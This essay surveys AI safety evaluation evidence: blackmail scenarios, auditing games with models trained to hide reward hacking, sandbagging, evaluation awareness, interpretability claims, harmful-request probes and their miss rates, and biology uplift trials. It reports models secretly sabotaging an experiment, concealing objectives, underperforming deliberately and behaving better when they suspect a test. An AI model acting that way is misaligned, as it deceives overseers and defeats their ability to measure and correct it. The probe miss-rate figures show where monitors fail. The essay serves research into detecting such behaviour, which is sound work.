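The argument for precautions therefore supports claims such as "developers should test new agents for blackmail" and "companies shouldn't rely on safety training alone", but not "AI agents are likely to blackmail their users". The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues undermines claims about propensity, prevalence and motive, but it doesn't refute the existence claim or offer evidence that the models are safe. They say that existing methods don't allow strong claims either way.

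### What planted flaws show about detection methods

Constructed scenarios test whether a model misbehaves. To test whether their methods would catch a model that hides its flaws, researchers use model organisms, which are models they have trained to have a particular flaw. Because they know what the flaw is, they can check whether an auditor has found it, which is impossible with an ordinary model whose flaws nobody knows.

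In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by means the designers didn't intend, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. In a separate experiment by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

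The first result shows that skilled auditors can uncover at least one concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often audits succeed. Three of the four succeeded, and even if they were a random sample of auditors, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19% to 99%. Because the game used a single, flawed model, it also can't measure how often auditors would report a flaw in a sound one, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* tries to make repeated comparisons of auditing tools possible by providing a collection of models with different hidden behaviours and different amounts of training against confessing them.

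More repetitions would give a more precise estimate of the success rate on planted flaws, but the success rate on flaws that arise in ordinary training could still be much lower. One reason is that researchers usually plant a flaw by training a model further on a narrow set of examples, which leaves unusually clear evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activations of 33 model organisms with those of the models they were made from. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the researchers measured them on unrelated text. The paper calls these traces "artificially strong" compared with realistic training, which mixes many kinds of data and objectives. A tool that relies on such traces could do well on model organisms but fail on a commercial model.

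Narrow training can also damage a model in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows two models that display their planted behaviour at similar rates but differ greatly in their ability to hold a conversation. An auditor might notice that the weaker one is odd without detecting the planted behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models they had trained to believe a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

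A method's failure on model organisms is often more informative than its success. If a tool misses a planted flaw that leaves strong traces, it will probably miss a similar flaw that leaves weaker ones. This inference does not hold if researchers trained the model organism to hide its flaw unusually well, because a naturally occurring flaw might then be easier to find.

### When a model recognises the test

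Evaluation awareness can push a measured rate in either direction. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and misbehaves in a share r₁ of them. In the other runs, it misbehaves in a share r₀. The researchers then measure

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀,

although r₀ is usually closer to what they want to know. If the model recognises 30% of the tests and r₀ is 10%, the measured rate is 7% when it always behaves well in the tests it recognises. If it treats those tests as a game and misbehaves in half of them, the measured rate is 22%.

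There is some evidence that a model can look a little more honest in a test than it would if it took the situation to be real. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that when the company suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested, deception increased by slightly more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic considered the effect modest.

The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Lynch and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario in which an agent objects to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 runs, more than any other model. One other model acted covertly once, and the remaining ten never did. This suggests that Gemini may have been playing a part, but it sabotaged the experiment about as often when it mentioned a test (7 of 12 runs) as when it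 didn't (4 of 8).

That experiment used a small number of runs. By the rule of three, a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a sabotage rate as high as about 15% in the same scenario. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for situations that produced failures and refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They don't treat the results as a ranking of models.

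Changes in evaluation awareness can distort comparisons over time, even for a single model. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If this model misbehaved in 10% of the tests it didn't recognise as tests, both before and after training, and never in the tests it recognised, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall from 9.8% to 7.9%. The training would appear to have made it safer.

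In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a check of the model's internal activations for signs that it suspected a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, these signs appeared in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Written comments about being tested were roughly 30% more common than with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this increase more to changes in how the model refused requests than to a large change in its reasoning. Anthropic's later card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a "significantly higher" rate of such comments than in earlier models. The 29% can't be compared with Apollo Research and OpenAI's 20.6% because the models, tests and detection methods all differed.

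A good score can be hard to interpret, as Claude Haiku 4.5 shows. Anthropic says its models have achieved perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests since Haiku 4.5, according to The Jerusalem Post. But in that model's system card, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often written that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations.

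Anthropic had also trained Haiku 4.5 on invented dilemmas resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only commercial Claude models trained this way. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of good behaviour in such dilemmas lowered the average misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%, and adding explanations of the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. Yet training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, produced a similar improvement on the tests and better results on a broader assessment. The test score alone couldn't have distinguished the two approaches, so developers who report such a score should also disclose whether they trained the model on similar scenarios.

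Researchers are looking for ways to make models treat an invented situation as real. Sutradhar and Roger trained a small model on documents about 10,000 false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt. On simple questions about false facts it hadn't seen in training, the model treated the fact as its own knowledge in 86% of answers, up from 9%. Their first attempts to use this in safety tests failed, often because small models already acted as if they believed ordinary invented scenarios. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source. They warn that this made their main measure of belief harder to trust, because it counts the same behavior.

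## Experiments on a model's internals

The activations that Anthropic checked for signs of evaluation awareness are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, try to learn what information these numbers carry and how they affect the output. If they succeed, a developer could detect a dangerous request or a hidden objective before the model does anything harmful.

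Interpretability papers often describe their findings with words such as "encodes", "controls" or "the mechanism", which can imply more than the experiments showed. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one.

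### Three questions about refusal

Suppose researchers run 1,000 prompts through a chatbot. For each prompt, they record the activations h at one layer and whether the chatbot refuses (y = 1) or complies (y = 0). A question about association is whether the activations help to predict refusal, that is, whether

p(y | h) ≠ p(y).

Refusal is decodable from a layer if the probability of refusal given the layer's activations differs from the overall probability of refusal. If the chatbot refuses 30% of all prompts but 90% of those that produce a certain pattern at this layer, the researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. The pattern might track violent words, which trigger refusals through another part of the model.

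To rule this out, the researchers can intervene. They replace the activations with a value of their choice, h̃, let the rest of the model run as usual, and compare

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y).

The "do" means the researchers set the activations instead of observing them. If the pattern only tracks violent words, writing it into the activations for all 1,000 prompts will leave the refusal rate at 30%. If the rate rises to 80%, the researchers can say changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still can't say they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards).

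A counterfactual question is about a single case. Suppose a user has already jailbroken the chatbot with a prompt x₀, and the developer asks what change to the activations would have made it refuse. The researchers need a value h̃ for which

y(x₀; h ← h̃) = 1,

meaning that the output for this prompt, with the activations changed to h̃, is a refusal. An average doesn't answer this. A rise from 30% to 80% could mean that the intervention turned half of the prompts into refusals and left the rest alone. It could also mean that it turned 60% into refusals and made the chatbot comply with 10% that it had previously refused. And an answer for x₀ applies only to x₀, unless the researchers have a model of the causes that connects it to other prompts.

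Researchers can test counterfactuals more directly in a language model than in medicine. No patient can both take a drug and not take it, but researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without an edit to see whether the edit produces a refusal. It is harder to link the edit to a statement that matters for safety, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". To do that, researchers need an edit that changes only the model's recognition of harm. They must also decide which other parts of the computation to hold fixed, which Joshi and colleagues consider essential to any counterfactual claim.

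### What each method measures

A probe is a simple classifier that provides evidence of association. A linear probe multiplies each of a layer's activations by a weight and adds up the results. If it classifies accurately, the information it relies on is available at that layer, but the model may never use that information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope that each one corresponds to a concept people can understand. Training minimises

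‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁,

where a is the original activation, φ(a) is the list of feature strengths, and ψ turns that list back into an activation. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises heavy use of features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

A dictionary can have far too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a description, such as "requests for dangerous chemicals". They then score the description by how well it predicts which new passages will activate the feature. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that these scores can be high even for random structure.

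Ablation and activation patching are interventions. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researchers copy one component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and check whether the answer moves towards Paris. The effect of patching component k is

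Δ(k) = F(with the patch) − F(without the patch),

where F could be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If F is −4 in the Colosseum run, +4 in the Eiffel Tower run and 0 after patching, the patch has closed half of the gap. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the choice of F can change which components look most important, and so can the choice of prompts.

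| Method | Level | A claim about refusal it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Association | "Refusal is decodable from layer 15." | Whether the model uses this information |
| Sparse autoencoder | Association | "A few features at a time are enough to reconstruct the activations behind refusals." | Whether a different dictionary would do as well |
| Automated description | Association | "This description predicts when the feature is active." | Whether the feature affects refusals |
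| Ablation | Intervention | "Removing these components lowers the refusal rate on our prompts." | Whether the same holds for other prompts |
| Activation patching | Intervention | "Copying this activation into harmless prompts causes refusals." | Whether refusals also arise in other ways |

A component can be involved in a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect. For example, if two components can each trigger a refusal on their own, the model still refuses when only one is ablated. A successful patch shows that a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary.

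### When several explanations fit the evidence

Evidence at the right level may still fit more than one answer. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence rules out every answer but one, or leaves only answers whose differences don't matter. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The two look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

The quality of a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions can't show which dictionary of features matches the concepts the model uses. Suppose one dictionary describes an activation as 3 units of "speech" and 1 unit of "music", and another describes it by the sum and difference of those numbers, 4 and 2. Both allow a perfect reconstruction. The penalty on using many features narrows the choice, but several dictionaries can still score about equally well.

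*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this problem on artificial data, for which the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The true features of real models aren't known, so researchers often check instead whether different autoencoders find the same features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite experiments in which they didn't, with about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

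The results of an intervention can also fit several explanations. In another study that Lin and Liu discuss, researchers patched the activation direction that appeared to correspond to a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Activating a direction at right angles to it produced the same change, so the experiment hadn't shown which direction the behaviour depended on.

Whole explanations can also conflict. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network performed the same task. A third paper later concluded that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the same case to argue that the field lacks systematic criteria for choosing between explanations. They propose several, including simplicity and success on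 data the researchers hadn't seen when they wrote the explanation.

An incomplete explanation matters for safety whenever a developer acts on it. For example, a developer might find a circuit (a group of components that together produce a behaviour) behind deceptive answers, disable it, and declare the problem solved. If a second circuit also produces deceptive answers, the deception can continue.

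### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how often claims in interpretability papers are worded more strongly than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026. They chose the papers to cover the main types of method, without a formal sampling scheme. They gave each claim two levels, one for its method and one for its wording. For methods, probing counted as association, for example, and activation patching as intervention. For wording, "predicts" and "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual.

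Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher level than their method, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to explain the gap. The rate averaged 64% in papers that searched for circuits and 35% in papers on applied or production systems.

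The 53.5% rate depends on how the coders read a few common verbs. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean "is decodable from", a claim that a probe is enough to support. The study's codebook treats the word as counterfactual, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. The coders also treated "may encode" as "encodes", reasoning that a hurried reader might do the same. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified the 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional wording, the rate fell to 47.0%.

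The coders were language models, which adds more uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and coded the claims under human oversight, and then seven models coded them again. Depending on the model, the second coding found gaps in 34.4% to 65.6% of the claims. Opus 4.5 was one of the seven, and with a fixed prompt it found gaps in only 41.9%, well below its original figure. Agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers had set a target of 0.6 in advance. The study is decent evidence that interpretability papers often use words a reader could take too strongly, but "about half" is a loose estimate. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing the study as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

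Lin and Liu checked whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. They list three for activation patching: the components under study must include every route by which the model produces the behaviour, the patch must not switch on a dormant route, and the measure of behaviour must capture the property of interest. Economists routinely state assumptions like these when they make causal claims, and Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same.

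Lin and Liu first examined ten papers, chosen to cover four types of method. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none explicitly. Five used a performance measure to support a causal claim without stating what would have to be true for the measure to support it. For example, a paper might report how completely a circuit reproduces a behaviour without considering whether other circuits would do so equally well. Three more did this with caveats, and the remaining two clearly distinguished the performance measure from the causal claim. One person coded all ten papers, and Lin and Liu accept that such a small, hand-picked sample can't show how common the problem is.

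Two people then independently coded 30 papers. Again, no paper received credit for a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers used a performance measure in place of an identification argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders often disagreed, with agreement scores of only 0.43 on whether a paper made this substitution and 0.26 on whether it disclosed its assumptions.

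Lin and Liu consider their firmest result to be that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, and an abstract wouldn't normally reveal whether the paper has such a section. The ten papers whose main text the coder searched are better evidence on this point.

### Is it enough that a tool works?

Many engineers would say that none of this matters if a tool works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues, who argue that researchers should choose measurable tasks that bring them closer to a larger goal, such as preventing misuse, and judge their methods by the results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* similarly argues that unless a method measurably improves performance on a useful task, it isn't clear that the research is making progress.

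Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task doesn't show when the tool will work elsewhere. The model may contain several patterns that predict the right answer in the test data, only one of which still does after deployment. A tool that relies on one of the others will pass the test and then fail. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

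In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. According to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on their post, the researchers held back new jailbreaks for this test. They expected a probe that used only a few interpretable features from the autoencoders to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, it did worse than an ordinary linear probe trained directly on the activations, which performed almost perfectly. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

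*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found similar results on a wider range of datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers describe several promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against. They don't rule out that sparse autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

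These results favour the pragmatic view, because tests on a real task revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the good reconstruction scores. Joshi and colleagues interpret the SAE-based probes' failure on new data as an identification problem, meaning that the training data didn't determine which features would carry over. That may be correct, but the linear probes did well without any guarantee of identification.

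However, the success of linear probes depended on the test. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of the probes only on fairly short inputs, then tested them on several other kinds, including very long ones. To make the long inputs, they combined prompts with whole repositories of computer code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the harmful inputs, they placed the request before the code, after it or just before the last repository.

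| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 3.94% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
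| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

The linear probe fails on long attacks because it averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only about 0.01% of the average in a 900,000-token prompt. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but that probe flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, because a longer prompt has more chances of producing a high score by accident. The selected probe averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window average, which nearly eliminated both missed attacks and false alarms on long prompts. It was not trained on long prompts, and including them made training 22 times as expensive in the team's experiments.

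The selected probe still missed 42% of the attacks in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden a harmful request in a story, and 26% of the attacks that developed over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed fewer of both but costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe for most prompts and sending the 8% with the least certain results to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error rate than either alone, but the margins of error were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

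Linear probes also did much worse on jailbreaks in the 2026 tests than the 2025 result suggests. The probe that averaged over all tokens missed 70% of known jailbreaks. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the harmful requests differed and the 2026 team chose its thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms. But anyone who took "linear probes detect harmful requests in new jailbreaks" as a general claim would have been badly wrong about this application.

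The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, and the probes' performance in practice also depends on how rare attacks are. At a hypothetical rate of one attack per 100,000 prompts, a million short prompts would contain ten attacks. With its test-set error rates, the selected probe would catch about nine of them and also flag around 7,000 harmless prompts, so a developer might want a second check before blocking anyone.

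Joshi and colleagues are right that success on one test set doesn't show where a tool will fail. Yet Kramár and colleagues found and fixed the failure on long prompts without identifying the concepts Gemini works with. They thought of a way deployment might differ from training, tested it and changed how the probe combined its scores. This works for differences a developer can anticipate. Attackers look for ones the developer missed, and a theory of when a tool will work under new conditions would be much more valuable against them. Joshi and colleagues still cite Kramár and colleagues' paper as a model of careful wording, because it describes what the probes detect and makes no claims about what the model "encodes".

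### A global workspace in Claude

The largest recent claim based on a model's internals came from Anthropic in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim that language models have a small, privileged set of internal representations that they can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

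The researchers found these representations with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It starts by measuring how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and all later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer. From J, the researchers can work out a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. The researchers define the J-space as everything they can build by combining a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

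A reading from the lens is evidence of association. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether this affects the answer, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Their main claim combines several results from both lens readings and interventions like this swap.

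| Part of the claim | Experiment | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lens shows what the model is about to name | Ask the model to think of a sport or a country, then compare the lens with its answer | Association | Usually a high correlation, which rises in later layers |
| The J-space determines what the model reports | Swap the chosen item for another | Intervention | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
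| The model can hold a concept in the J-space on request | Tell it to think about a concept while copying unrelated text | Intervention on the prompt | The concept often appeared, but almost never without the instruction |
| The J-space carries steps in reasoning | Swap an unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | Intervention | The answer changed as predicted in 54–70% of trials, depending on the model |
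| Many processes use the same content | Make the same kind of swap across 16 types of question | Intervention | It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Automatic tasks don't depend on it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model continues a Spanish text | Intervention | Little or no effect in eight passages |

Most of the evidence therefore comes from interventions, which makes it stronger than suggestive readings alone. The researchers also tested whether the J-space is "privileged". They built a representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space.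 This supports the claim that the J-space mediates these answers. It doesn't show that every chain of reasoning passes through the J-space, and even the direct swaps failed in at least 30% of the trials.

The claim that many processes share the same content has weaker support, because the swap failed in most trials at normal strength. It failed mainly when the lens had barely detected the original concept, as with number words. The researchers suggest that the model may do some calculations outside the workspace, or that the lens may use the wrong directions for small numbers. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

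The boundary of the J-space also depends partly on a choice the researchers made. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an activation can be expressed as many different combinations of the lens's directions. They choose one by limiting how many directions a combination may use, and they describe the limit as somewhat arbitrary. A different limit would move some activity into or out of the J-space, so figures such as 10–15% partly reflect the limit they chose. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers regard it as an incomplete picture of the workspace.

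The title refers to "language models", but the main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated key results on two other models from the same developer, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model. This suggests that the lens itself works on models other than Claude, but *J-Space* doesn't replicate the full set of swaps.

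Two safety uses of the lens provide evidence of different strength. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens displayed words such as "secretly" and "trick". This is an association, found in a model with a planted flaw. In other tests, the lens displayed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. Because the removal is an intervention, it is better evidence that recognising the test affected the model's behaviour.

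None of these experiments directly tests whether "global workspace" is the right name, because that depends on which properties define a workspace, a question of construct validity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has many of the functions of a workspace but only some of the structure. According to the theory, for example, signals in the brain travel back and forth between regions, whereas the sharing the researchers observed happens in a single pass through the model's layers.

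Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The experts included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the research, but it also makes their commentary less independent than a review of a finished paper.

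Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. It opens by contrasting the brain activity that people can consciously access with the rest, and this comparison with the brain makes it easy to read the result as a claim about consciousness. An experiment that swaps "spider" for "ant" can show what the model uses to count legs, but not whether the model experiences anything while doing so.

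## Pilots and randomised trials with people

The tests described so far examine a model by itself, but many safety claims are about what people can do with a model's help. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more people achieve with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. Measuring it requires people to attempt the same tasks with and without the system.

Researchers have often studied whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. If it does, it could speed up useful research, but it could also help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The studies include benchmarks, a study of novices at computers, small laboratory pilots and a large randomised trial. The evidence that AI helps gets weaker as the tests get closer to real laboratory work, perhaps partly because a trial in which few people succeed can easily miss a real effect.

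### Novices at a computer

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models, working alone, scored 55% to 61%. These scores show that models can answer questions written by experts. A novice could get much less out of the same model, because they may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

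In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with biology tasks, using 57 participants and eight benchmarks. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had a science background and could program, typically did one longer task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

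Novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test with AI and 5.1% without it. AI helped on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues think AI had less to add on this task because they had given every participant the key scientific paper.

Zhang and colleagues' overall result is an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices with AI compared with those without it. They summarise this as novices with AI being "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of about 0.053, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Their adjusted figures are similar, at about 5% without AI and over 17%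 with it. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large gain.

This is good evidence that AI helps novices with biology tasks on a computer, although the results for six of the eight benchmarks come from only ten people. It also shows that the score a model gets by itself can overstate what a novice achieves with it. On LAB-Bench, another of the benchmarks, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices with access to AI scored 42.2%.

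Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of "tacit technical knowledge", which is skill that people acquire through practice, such as learning to see whether cells are healthy. No participants handled cells, so the study can't show whether AI makes up for a lack of this skill. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question how their results translate to physical laboratories.

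### Why a pilot can't settle the question

Before 2025, few studies had put novices in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that public studies of hands-on work are rare, and are very short or limited to ten participants or fewer.

Small studies like these are useful as pilots. A pilot tests whether a larger study is feasible, whether people understand the tasks and whether the measures work. Ten participants are often enough for this. If an instruction confuses 30% of people, the chance that it confuses at least one of ten participants is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

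Ten people are far too few to measure uplift, though. Suppose 5% of novices would succeed with the internet alone and 20% would succeed with AI. This would be a fourfold uplift, yet the chance that nobody succeeds in a pilot with five people in each group is

0.95⁵ × 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.77 × 0.33 ≈ 0.25.

In about a quarter of such pilots, nobody in either group would succeed. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least four of the five people in the AI group succeeded and nobody in the other group did, or if all five succeeded and one person in the other group did. At these success rates, that would happen in about one pilot in 190. A pilot can also appear to show uplift that doesn't exist. If AI made no difference and both groups had a 5% success rate, the AI group would still do better in about 18% of pilots.

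A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 5% and 20%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 72. A common refinement, which uses the average of the two rates to set the threshold for significance, raises the number to about 75. Smaller effects need many more people, because the difference between the rates is squared in the denominator.

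### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran a trial of about this size at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

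Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions for reaching them. Three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless materials in place of dangerous ones. The other two tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA.

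Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Participants did know whether they had AI, which is unavoidable in a trial of this kind.

Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also gives the results for each task.

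| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The risk ratio for the main outcome was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), meaning the success rate in the AI group was 79% of the rate in the internet group.

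The most promising result was for cell culture, where the AI group's success rate was about 14 percentage points higher than the internet group's. A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a P value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 2 points in favour of the internet group to 29 points in favour of the AI group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, a statistically significant difference.

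Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This result deserves less weight than the one for all 153 participants. People who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, so leaving them out can undo the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one P value fell below 0.05. They write that AI "did improve" performance in cell culture, but "probably improved" would fit their evidence better.

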